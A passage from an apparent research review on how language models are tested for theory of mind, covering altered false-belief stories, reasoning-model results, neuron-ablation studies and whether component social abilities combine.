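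GPT-4o fell short of full agreement in both tasks. This shows that its predictions and inferences aren't always consistent with each other. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that the two are unrelated, which is a stronger claim than the result supports.

### Scoring each step

A right answer can also hide an earlier mistake. Suppose a story first says that an opaque bag contains sweets, and then that its label says "vegetables". A model might record that Esther, who has just found the bag, believes it contains sweets, and then change her belief to vegetables when it reads about the label. Its final answer is right, but it first assumed that Esther knew what the reader knew.

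Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, designed a test that catches such mistakes. They recorded what the character believes at each sentence and compared this with the models' own step-by-step records. The test has 1,088 questions and ten kinds of alteration, five from Ullman and five new.

One of the new alterations meets the non-merging criterion, unlike most of Ullman's. Esther gets a gift box from her parents and can tell by shaking it that it holds something like chocolate truffles or licorice. She has told them that truffles are the only sweets she likes, so she expects truffles, but the box contains licorice. A model that reports the real contents gives the wrong answer, and the box has no label for it to repeat.

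The table shows average scores for six open models from 2023 and 2024.

| Story | Direct answer | With a belief recorded after each sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 67.2% | 89.6% |
| Unrelated details added | 66.7% | 78.6% |
| Question about another character | 71.5% | 77.1% |
| Misleading statement from a known trickster | 36.1% | 61.1% |
| Transparent container | 38.9% | 43.5% |
| "On" instead of "in" | 32.9% | 24.2% |
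| Character can't read the label | 35.4% | 27.1% |
| Belief depends on what someone likes | 37.6% | 25.5% |

Unrelated details hardly affected the direct answers, so a longer or unfamiliar story isn't enough to cause the large drops. The models particularly struggled to work out what someone could see or read. Recording beliefs helped most with the trickster but made several other alterations harder. Judging from the percentages, however, each model answered no more than about 14 questions of each kind, so small differences mean little.

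Nickel and colleagues also found that models tended to answer correctly when their record of beliefs was correct. The correlations ranged from 0.31 for Yi 34B to 0.58 for Llama 3 70B, and they conclude that the models mostly relied on their written steps. But a record counted as correct only if it ended with the right belief, which is also the answer to the question, so some correlation was inevitable. One model, Mixtral, gave better answers when it wrote out the steps, even when the steps were wrong.

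### A bias that people share

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) compared people with 41 open-weight models from various families. In 34% of the models, answers depended on what a character could know. Larger models were more sensitive to this, but none fully accounted for the effect of a character's knowledge on people's answers.

The models' results also led to a new hypothesis about people. Both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief after the words "John thinks" than after "John looks in the". The size of this bias in people fell within the range for the models, but people were more sensitive than the models to what John could know. Trott and colleagues conclude that patterns in language could explain the bias in people but not their sensitivity to knowledge.

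Ullman's results for GPT-3.5 fit the same pattern. In all four altered cat stories, the model gave the old location a higher probability after "thinks" than after "will look for". The difference was largest for Mark, who had moved the cat himself, with 99% after "thinks" and 54% after "will look for".

People evidently respond to wording and also keep track of what others know, so a model's sensitivity to wording doesn't show that it can't do both. It is more informative to measure how much the model's answers change when only the character's knowledge changes.

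### What reasoning models change

Ullman's stories have been public since 2023, so newer models may have seen them in training. De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories based on the same changes and gave them to reasoning models. They marked both the answer and the explanation, and gave half marks to a model that corrected itself when asked why.

The table combines their results into two groups. In four of the 14 questions, the moved object stays in plain view, either in a transparent container or on top of something.

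| Model | Object in plain view (4 questions) | Other altered stories (10 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 90% |
| Grok-3-mini | 0% | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 85% |
| Claude, without reasoning | 0% | 70% |

Claude's results suggest that reasoning helps, but they come from only ten questions. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and writes the label himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes because the label would override his memory. When asked why, it corrected itself. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at using abilities they already have, rather than giving them new ones.

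But they also report that on a reworded version of ToMi, a benchmark of stories about moved objects, when OpenAI's o3-mini reasoned for longer, it got better at questions about false beliefs and worse at questions about true ones.

| o3-mini's reasoning effort | False beliefs | True beliefs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| Medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| High | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

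On a test with only false beliefs, o3-mini would have appeared to improve from 62.5% to almost 100%. With true beliefs included, it didn't improve at all, and mainly became more inclined to treat characters as mistaken. For o1, however, more effort raised the true-belief score from 37% to 49% and left the false-belief score almost unchanged.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* reports that longer reasoning can directly hurt performance. On Hi-ToM, the benchmark of nested beliefs, o3's score fell from 0.838 at the lowest reasoning effort to 0.693 at the highest. Effort made little difference on two easier benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on Hi-ToM were also mostly long, most commonly about 8,000 to 10,000 characters.

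The test settings may explain part of this. The study limited output to 2,048 tokens, very roughly 8,000 characters of English, for models that allowed a limit. Some long answers may have hit the limit before reaching a conclusion. That would also help explain why cutting the reasoning short and demanding an answer improved scores. Repeating the test with a much higher limit would show whether the limit affected the results.

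The same study found signs of a shortcut based on the answer options. When the researchers removed the options from Hi-ToM, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 0.549 to 0.691, while Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell from 0.557 to 0.510. In one trace, a reasoning model tried to justify the options instead of working through the story. Removing options may also shorten the reasoning, so the problem of length may partly explain this result.

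### Higher scores without readable reasoning

Training can raise scores without teaching a model to explain what anyone believes. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models on 3,200 theory of mind questions in two ways. Reinforcement learning rewarded a model for correct answers and correctly formatted reasoning, but not for the quality of that reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning trained it on the correct answers alone.

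The researchers then tested the models on questions with four layers of belief, one more than in the Hi-ToM-style training questions. GPT-4o scored 46.2%.

| Model size | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Correct answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 23.8% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
| 1.5 billion | 25.2% | 89.3% | 86.2% |
| 3 billion | 27.5% | 88.2% | 92.7% |
| 7 billion | 28.8% | 82.8% | 94.0% |

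Reinforcement learning made the smaller models write much less. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses on Hi-ToM became 88% shorter while its accuracy nearly doubled. It often repeated its answer in place of reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter models kept writing at length. One of them, a version that accepts longer inputs, tracked who knew what in its reasoning, and GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 30.5% to 77.3% when it received this reasoning without the concluding sentence.

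Lu and colleagues suggest that models can solve current benchmarks by learning rules that fit the way the stories were generated. Models trained on answers alone scored highly without having to produce any reasoning, which supports this. But a model that writes out little reasoning may still track beliefs internally, and only evidence from inside the model could show whether it does.

### Deciding what a failure means

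A wrong answer to an altered task can come from a shortcut, a missing component ability or an auxiliary demand. One of the plain-view stories from de Haan and colleagues shows how to tell these apart. Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. Lin moves it onto a suitcase and leaves. Adu comes back into the room, and the story says that he doesn't know what happened while he was away. The expected answer is that he will look for the flower on the suitcase, where he can see it, but every model got this wrong.

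1. **Check the answer key.** The story doesn't say that Adu looks around the room, so "on the chest" may be a reasonable answer. Testers should add that he looks around and give both versions to people. If the models answer correctly once he looks around, there may be no failure to explain.
2. **Look for a shortcut.** The next story should make the familiar answer wrong without requiring any inference about what Adu can see. In one such story, Lin phones Adu to say he will move the flower. All the reasoning models got this right, so they weren't always naming the place where Adu had left it. They could still be following a narrower rule, such as naming that place unless someone tells Adu otherwise.
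3. **Test the auxiliary demand without a mind.** The tester can ask whether a photograph taken from the doorway would show the flower. A model that says no lacks the physical knowledge the story requires. This would support de Haan and colleagues, who think the models fail because they can't picture the scene.
4. **State the missing inference.** If the model knows that the flower is visible, the tester can add "Adu sees the flower on the suitcase" and, as a control, "Adu sees the clock on the wall". If only the first sentence helps, the model is probably failing to infer what Adu notices. If the model still answers "on the chest" after reading that he sees the flower, a shortcut is more likely.

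In *Mind Your Theory*, Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) distinguish deciding whether and how deeply to reason about minds from drawing the right inference. A model that misses an inference may have failed at either step. Asking "What can Adu see?" before the main question helps to tell these failures apart. If adding that question is enough to correct the answer, the model could draw the inference but hadn't recognised that it needed to.

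Ullman's results already cover the first two steps for GPT-3.5. In his version of the story, John looked around the room, but GPT-3.5 still gave the old location. It also gave the old location after Mark's phone call, and even for Mark himself, so a shortcut is the most likely explanation. The newer models passed the phone call story, and the version they failed did not mention Adu looking around.

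## Whether the abilities are distinct, and whether they add up to social reasoning

Breaking social reasoning into rationality, counterfactual reasoning, perspective switching and cognitive flexibility suggests that these are separate abilities, so a system can have some without the others. It also suggests that a system with all four can reason socially.

### What a dissociation shows

Researchers often argue that two abilities are separate by pointing to a dissociation, in which someone does well on one and badly on the other. For example, a model might do well on tests of perspective switching and badly on tests of flexibility.

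| | Perspective switching | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 90% | 50% |
| Model Y | 60% | 80% |

Model X's scores alone are weak evidence that the abilities are distinct. Both tests could measure one general ability, and the flexibility test could simply be harder. The same explanation could apply to children, who tend to master counterfactual questions before false-belief questions.

Model Y scores higher than another model on one test and lower on the other. This could not happen if both scores depended on a single ability and having more of it never lowered a score. Psychologists call this crossed pattern a double dissociation.

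But even a double dissociation shows only that the two tests demand different things, and the difference may be an auxiliary demand. Model X might lose track of long prompts, which would hurt it at card sorting but not on a short story. Riemer and colleagues found a double dissociation in games of rock, paper, scissors. Llama-2 70B predicted an unchanging opponent's moves well but responded badly, while a version of DeepSeek-R1 responded well but predicted much less accurately. So prediction and response don't depend on a single ability in these models. But a player can respond well to such an opponent by repeating whatever won last time, so the result doesn't show that social reasoning has two separate parts.

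Correlations are just as easy to misread. Bigger models are better at almost everything, so scores for two separate abilities can correlate strongly across models. The correlation between closely related abilities can be weak if the tests are unreliable, or if hardly any model beats chance on one of them, as with self-knowledge in Ackerman's game.

### Predicting a move and acting on the prediction

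Zhang, Hedden and Chia (2012), in *Perspective-Taking and Depth of Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Sequential-Move Games*, tried to separate two steps in people's reasoning: working out what a player will do, and choosing sensibly in light of the answer. Their games have four cells and start in cell A. The player whose turn it is either stops the game, so that both players collect the points in the current cell, or moves it to the next cell. Here is one example:

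| Cell | Who decides | Points for Player I | Points for Player II |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Player I | 2 | 3 |
| B | Player II | 1 | 2 |
| C | Player I | 3 | 4 |
| D | Nobody (the game ends) | 4 | 1 |

At B, Player II should stop and take 2 points. C offers Player II 4 points, but Player I would then move to D, leaving Player II with 1. Player I should foresee this and stop at A, because moving to B would earn 1 point instead of 2. Someone who overlooks the last move will expect Player II to go for the 4 points, and so will move on from A.

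Zhang and colleagues analysed the answers of 64 students, 28 playing as Player I and 36 as Player II. Everyone answered the same two questions, first about the best move at B and then about the best move at A. The question about B concerned Player II's own move, while Player I had to anticipate an opponent who would in turn be anticipating Player I. An answer about A that didn't fit the student's own answer about B counted as a rationality error, even if the answer about B was wrong.

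After the first few games, students playing as Player I took the last move into account about 65% as often as those playing as Player II. The two groups made rationality errors at about the same rate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning deeply about an opponent and using the result rationally are separate processes.

This is a dissociation in one direction only. Changing the role affected depth but not rationality errors, practice improved both, and nothing in the experiment affected rationality errors alone. If acting on a prediction is just the easier step, an extra difficulty could impair only the harder step. The students were also not randomly assigned to roles, because the data for Player I came from an earlier experiment. If adding a time limit to the question about A alone raised rationality errors and left the predictions unchanged, the case for two processes would be much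 stronger.

The students were weak at predicting and good at acting on their predictions, while Llama-2 70B showed the reverse pattern. This hints at a double dissociation between people and models, but the games were too different for a direct comparison.

### Weak links between tests in adults

If theory of mind is one ability, people who do well on one test of it should tend to do well on others. Montgomery, Tompkins and Feng (2024), in *The theory of mind construct in adulthood*, gave 207 students five such tests:

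- answering questions about nested beliefs in stories
- explaining remarks such as white lies and ironic comments (the Strange Stories test)
- choosing a word for the mental state shown in a photograph of someone's eyes
- describing what two animated triangles are doing
- rating their own ability to see things from another person's point of view.

The correlations between the tests ranged from −0.03 to 0.27. The highest was between nested beliefs and Strange Stories, both of which require the reader to represent what a character thinks. Montgomery and colleagues also cite a study by Warnell and Redcay in which no correlation exceeded 0.125.

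Part of the reason is that the tests are unreliable, meaning that a person's answers to different items on the same test don't agree well. A standard formula estimates what the correlation would be with perfectly reliable tests:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

The reliabilities were 0.69 for nested beliefs and 0.48 for Strange Stories, and correcting for them raises the correlation between the two tests from 0.27 to about 0.47. The eyes test had a reliability of only 0.31, and the same correction raises its correlation with nested beliefs from 0.11 to 0.24. These corrections are rough, but even the higher figure is far below 1. Nearly all the participants were about 19 years old, and a more varied group might show stronger correlations.

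The students also took a card-sorting test of flexibility, which correlated at 0.13 with nested beliefs and 0.08 with Strange Stories. Flexibility and theory of mind therefore seem largely separate in these adults, although most of them may have been flexible enough to answer the untimed questions. The study didn't measure counterfactual reasoning or rationality.

*Executive functions and theory of mind across age* (Galletta, Califano and Santoro, 2021) reports that adults who found it harder to switch tasks were also worse at appreciating another person's point of view. But this is a conference abstract that gives no sample size. Both skills also declined with age, which could explain the link.

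### A stronger link in young children

Flexibility is one of the executive functions, along with working memory and inhibition (holding back a response). In *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood*, Devine and Hughes (2014) combined 102 studies of 9,994 children aged three to six and found a moderate association between executive function and false-belief understanding. The association was similar across cultures and largely consistent across different tests of executive function.

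According to Im-Bolter (2016), the two share 15% of their variance, or 8% after accounting for verbal ability (equivalent to correlations of about 0.39 and 0.28). In *The roles of language and executive function*, Li and Leung (2024) found that language predicted false-belief reasoning among 160 Mandarin-speaking children, even after they accounted for age and executive function.

*The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* explains that the link may arise because false-belief tests require executive function, for example to resist answering with the truth, as well as an understanding of beliefs. Alternatively, children may need executive function to develop that understanding.

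Devine and Hughes favour a combination of the two. They found that early executive function predicted later false-belief understanding but not the other way round, as one would expect if executive function helped the understanding develop. But the asymmetry alone doesn't settle whether it does, because children with strong executive function at three may well still have it at five, when it would help them take the test.

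Two abilities could also depend on each other while a child is acquiring them and then become independent in adulthood. Dowker and Frye (2025) note in *Theory of mind in relation to other cognitive abilities, volume II* that researchers still disagree about whether theory of mind is a single thing.

### Disabling parts of a language model

Researchers can disable chosen parts of a language model and see which tasks it then does worse on, which they can't do with healthy people. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, did this with six open-weight models from 2024 and early 2025. Their 46 tasks covered language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and logic), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

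For each task, they wrote pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers. If Ali has just won a competition, for example, he feels joyful, but if he has just lost, he feels sad. They then estimated how much each neuron contributed to the answer:

importance = (activity on the original question − activity on the altered question) × effect of a small change in activity on the answer

The researchers replaced the activity of the top 0.1% of neurons for one task with the values from the altered questions while the model did a different task. The table shows the average fall in accuracy.

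| Source of the disabled neurons | Fall on other tasks of the same type | Fall on tasks of other types |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is a double dissociation. Disabling the neurons for either social or physical tasks harmed that kind of task more than the others. The models therefore use at least some different neurons for social questions than for physics or logic.

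The neurons might respond to a topic instead of a type of reasoning, since social questions mention people and feelings. Han and colleagues reply that GPT-2, an old model, can represent the meanings of such words but can't solve the reasoning tasks, and that it didn't show the division between the three types of reasoning. This is some evidence against the topic explanation, although GPT-2 also differs from the other models in size and training.

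The effect within social reasoning was the smallest of the four. The nine social tasks cover emotions, beliefs, goals, relationships and norms, which may have less in common than the formal tasks do. Some of the formal tasks are the same kinds of sums written in digits and in words, so it is unsurprising that they share neurons. None of the social tasks isolates any of the four component abilities, so the study supports treating social reasoning as partly distinct but doesn't show how it divides into separate abilities.

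The same method could test the four abilities directly. The muddy children puzzles in which a tree hides Alice from either Bob or Cath would make a suitable pair, because their answers differ. Researchers could write similar pairs for each ability and check whether disabling the neurons for one ability leaves the other three intact. This would work only with a model that can solve the puzzles. Han and colleagues required models to get both questions right in at least 60% of the pairs for each task.

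### What theory of mind shares with other tasks

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, looked for mechanisms that theory of mind shares with pragmatic reasoning (working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words). In each of 20 models, they compared unit activity on theory of mind stories with activity on matched control stories, such as one about an out-of-date bus timetable. They then zeroed the units whose activity differed most, up to 1% of the total. As a control, they zeroed an equal number of units whose activity hardly differed.

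Disabling the theory of mind units lowered scores on both theory of mind and pragmatic tasks, by slightly more than disabling the control units did. On the scale of the study's statistical model, theory of mind scores fell by 0.25, which was 0.06 more than with the control units, and pragmatic scores fell by 0.30, which was 0.07 more. About three quarters of each drop therefore seems to come from disabling units in general.

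Contrary to one prediction, disabling the theory of mind units didn't reliably harm pragmatic reasoning more than basic language, even though basic language skills didn't reliably get worse. It also did similar damage to entity tracking, such as keeping track of which object is in which box. Theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning may therefore share a general ability to keep track of information rather than anything specific to minds. Tsvilodub and colleagues accordingly call their evidence suggestive.

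These results don't contradict those of Han and colleagues, whose language tasks tested grammar and word meanings instead of what speakers intend.

### How a model looks up a belief

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the steps in more detail in three models, including Llama-3-70B. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer and Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model answers as follows:

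1. It labels each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. Where each drink is mentioned, it stores that drink's label with the labels of the matching character and object.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it uses their labels to find the label "second drink".
4. It uses that label to retrieve the word "coffee".

To test this, the researchers copied the model's internal activity from another story into the original one. Suppose the answer to the other story is its first drink, "tea", and the first drink in the original story is "beer", which is not that story's answer. If the copied activity encodes only the label "first drink", the model should answer "beer". That would be evidence that the label was copied, because "beer" is the wrong answer to both stories. Llama-3-70B gave such answers when the researchers copied activity from the middle of its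 processing. When they copied it from near the end, the model answered "tea", so by then it had already retrieved the word.

If the story also states that one character can see what the other does, the model creates an additional label for this. Copying that label into a story where the character can't see the other's actions changes the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink.

This is good evidence that the models weren't relying only on word associations, such as the one between coffee and cups. But nobody in these stories has a false belief. "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" has the same answer as "What did Carla put in the cup?", so a model only needs to keep track of what each character did. Prakash and colleagues also found the mechanism in the stories by Gandhi and colleagues, some of which involve false beliefs. They analysed only questions that the models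 answered correctly, so the study doesn't explain why models fail on altered stories.

This and the entity-tracking result make it harder to distinguish an ability from an auxiliary demand. Keeping track of facts may be a large part of how these models track beliefs, although testers usually treat it as a distraction from theory of mind.

### Whether human categories fit an AI system

The four abilities come from research on people. A language model learns by predicting text, so its internal parts might be organised differently. It might use the same mechanism to reason about beliefs and about boxes, or it might use different mechanisms for stories about fruit and stories about films. GPT-4o's inconsistent answers in tests by Muchovej and colleagues suggest the second possibility. A human category such as perspective switching would then group mechanisms that are unrelated inside the model.

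The best evidence against this objection comes from Han and colleagues. When they grouped the 46 tasks purely by which neurons they shared, the groups closely matched the four types, which were based on networks in the human brain. But the division into four types is much coarser than the one between, say, perspective switching and counterfactual reasoning. Han and colleagues also acknowledge that many of their tasks have not been checked against human brain activity.

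A defender could also reply that the four abilities describe what tasks require, however the solver works internally. Anyone who solves the muddy children puzzle has to take account of what Bob can see, whether or not they have a separate mechanism for doing so. This justifies altering a task to find errors, but it isn't enough to predict how a model will do on other tasks. If a model scores 90% on one test of perspective switching, a tester can expect a similar score on another only if the model solves both in a similar way. The weak correlation between card sorting and task switching in the study by Haznitrama and colleagues is a reason to be cautious about assuming that it does.

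### From four abilities to social reasoning

The claim that a system with all four abilities can reason socially, when the evidence is a set of test scores, depends on three premises:

1. A high score on a test of each ability shows that the system has it.
2. A system that has the abilities will use them together when a situation requires it.
3. Nothing else is needed.

The first premise fails whenever a component test has its own shortcut, as some tests of rationality and counterfactual reasoning do. Dividing a test into parts therefore doesn't remove the problem, though a system would need a different shortcut for each part.

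To test the second premise, a tester has to know what score to expect if the abilities do combine. Suppose a task requires all four, and a model fails each one on 10% of questions. If it always fails on the same questions, it should still get 90% of the full tasks right. If the failures never coincide, it should get 60%. In general, the expected score is at least

100% − the sum of the failure rates

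so only a score below 60% would clearly show a failure to combine. This assumes that each step is no harder in the full task than it was alone.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B fell below this minimum in the study with the toy monkey and the card. It scored 34% on the full task, although its results on the separate parts implied at least 51%. This example is uncertain, though, because the answer key is doubtful.

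Asking a model to go through the steps in order doesn't reliably make it combine them well. In the game used in *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026), a seeker scores a point by making the same choice as the opponent and loses one otherwise, while a hider scores the reverse. Before moving, the model had to describe the opponent's strategy, predict the next move and name the best reply. This raised GPT-5.4's score as hider by 9.0 points per 50-round match, but its gain as seeker was only 1.7 points, which could be chance. The same format lowered Qwen2.5-32B's scores by 27 to 32 points against an opponent that repeated winning moves and changed losing ones, although the prompts being compared also differed in other ways.

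A model may also have an ability but use it only when asked. Hu and colleagues point out that people attribute goals and emotions even to simple moving shapes without being told to, whereas models often need a prompt before they reason about minds.

### What the list may leave out

Rationality, as defined here, takes goals as given, and none of the other three abilities is about recognising what people want or feel. For example, Tom could tell every guest the new time and still ruin Ana's evening if she has just lost her job and wants to be alone.

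One reply is that desires and emotions are just more things to which the four abilities can be applied. Tom would need to switch to Ana's perspective to realise that she wouldn't enjoy a party, just as he does to work out what she knows. But a test of perspective switching that asks only about beliefs wouldn't show whether he could do this. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that they could better predict 48 models' accuracy on theory of mind tests if they knew whether a test involved desires, emotions, intentions, percepts or non-literal communication.

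*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test covering beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge, in which models play characters and state their thoughts before speaking. Even strong models did worse than people, particularly on false beliefs, so emotions are not necessarily where models are weakest.

The study by Xie and colleagues points to a clearer omission, the ability to infer what someone believes from how they behave. In the Sally story, the reader learns what Sally saw, but a hide-and-seek player must work out what the opponent expects from the opponent's past moves alone. GPT-5.4's estimates of its opponent's beliefs had about twice the error of a constant guess. When Xie and colleagues gave it the correct beliefs, it chose the best move 96% of the time, up from 67%. The comparison covers only six matches, but the difference is large. A test that supplied the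 beliefs and measured only what the model did with them would miss its weakness at inferring them.

### Matching behaviour or matching computation

Whether a system with high scores reasons socially also depends on what counts as reasoning. Hu and colleagues distinguish two standards. Suppose people see someone's action A and infer a mental state M using some mental process f, while a model uses its own process f′ to infer M′:

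people: f(A) = M

model: f′(A) = M′

On the behavioural standard, the model has theory of mind if M′ matches M. On the computational standard, f′ must match f as well. A stricter version also requires f to be theory-like, meaning that a person works backwards from an action to the beliefs and desires that would have caused it.

Hu and colleagues favour the computational standard. They compare an AI's high score to a robot passing the mirror test. In that test, an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection, and touching the forehead is supposed to show that it recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but that wouldn't make the test invalid for children.

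The best reply for the behavioural side is that the robot fails as soon as the test changes, for instance if the dot is on somebody else's forehead. A good enough set of behavioural tests would catch that failure, and testers can search for the hardest cases. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes ExploreToM, a 2024 method that searched for difficult belief-tracking stories and reduced the accuracy of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B to just above chance. People also decide that a colleague understands others without inspecting the colleague's neurons.

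The computational side can reply that many different processes would give the same answers on any finite set of tests. A colleague who passes a few tests will probably handle new situations much as others do, because people have broadly similar brains, but a model that passes the same tests may not. Knowing how the model gets its answers would help predict where it will fail. Hu and colleagues add that listing every behaviour that theory of mind makes possible would be an endless task.

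In practice, the two sides may recommend similar tests. For example, Hu and colleagues praise the AGENT benchmark for focusing on computation. It trains a model on scenes where someone saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking round a pit, then tests the model on scenes where someone goes through a hole in a barrier. This still measures behaviour, but learning a rule about bridges won't help the model pass.

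The computational standard also has a problem, because psychologists disagree about what f is. People may work backwards from a theory, imagine themselves in the other person's place, read some mental states directly from what they see, or use shortcuts. Requiring a model to match one of these processes seems too strict if the aim is only to know whether it will handle new situations. For that purpose, it matters more whether f′ is general than whether it resembles the human process. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies differently from a person with pen and paper, but its method also works for new numbers.

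Sohail and colleagues tried to learn about f′ from choices alone. In the game between employee and employer, they compared several explanations of each player's moves. A player might repeat moves that had worked, predict the employer from past moves, or also consider how the employer would react to the player's own moves. The last explanation fitted people best. Xie and colleagues object that the best-fitting explanation of a model's choices need not be what the model computes. It is also only the best of the explanations the researchers compared.

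Looking inside a model brings researchers closer to an answer, but Hu and colleagues warn that they still have to decide what would count as theory of mind. The lookback mechanism, for example, keeps separate records of what each character did or could see, and uses the right one to answer a question about that character. This could count as a simple form of theory of mind if the term means tracking what others know, but not if it requires a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, because the mechanism retrieves facts from the story without explaining why anyone acts as they do.
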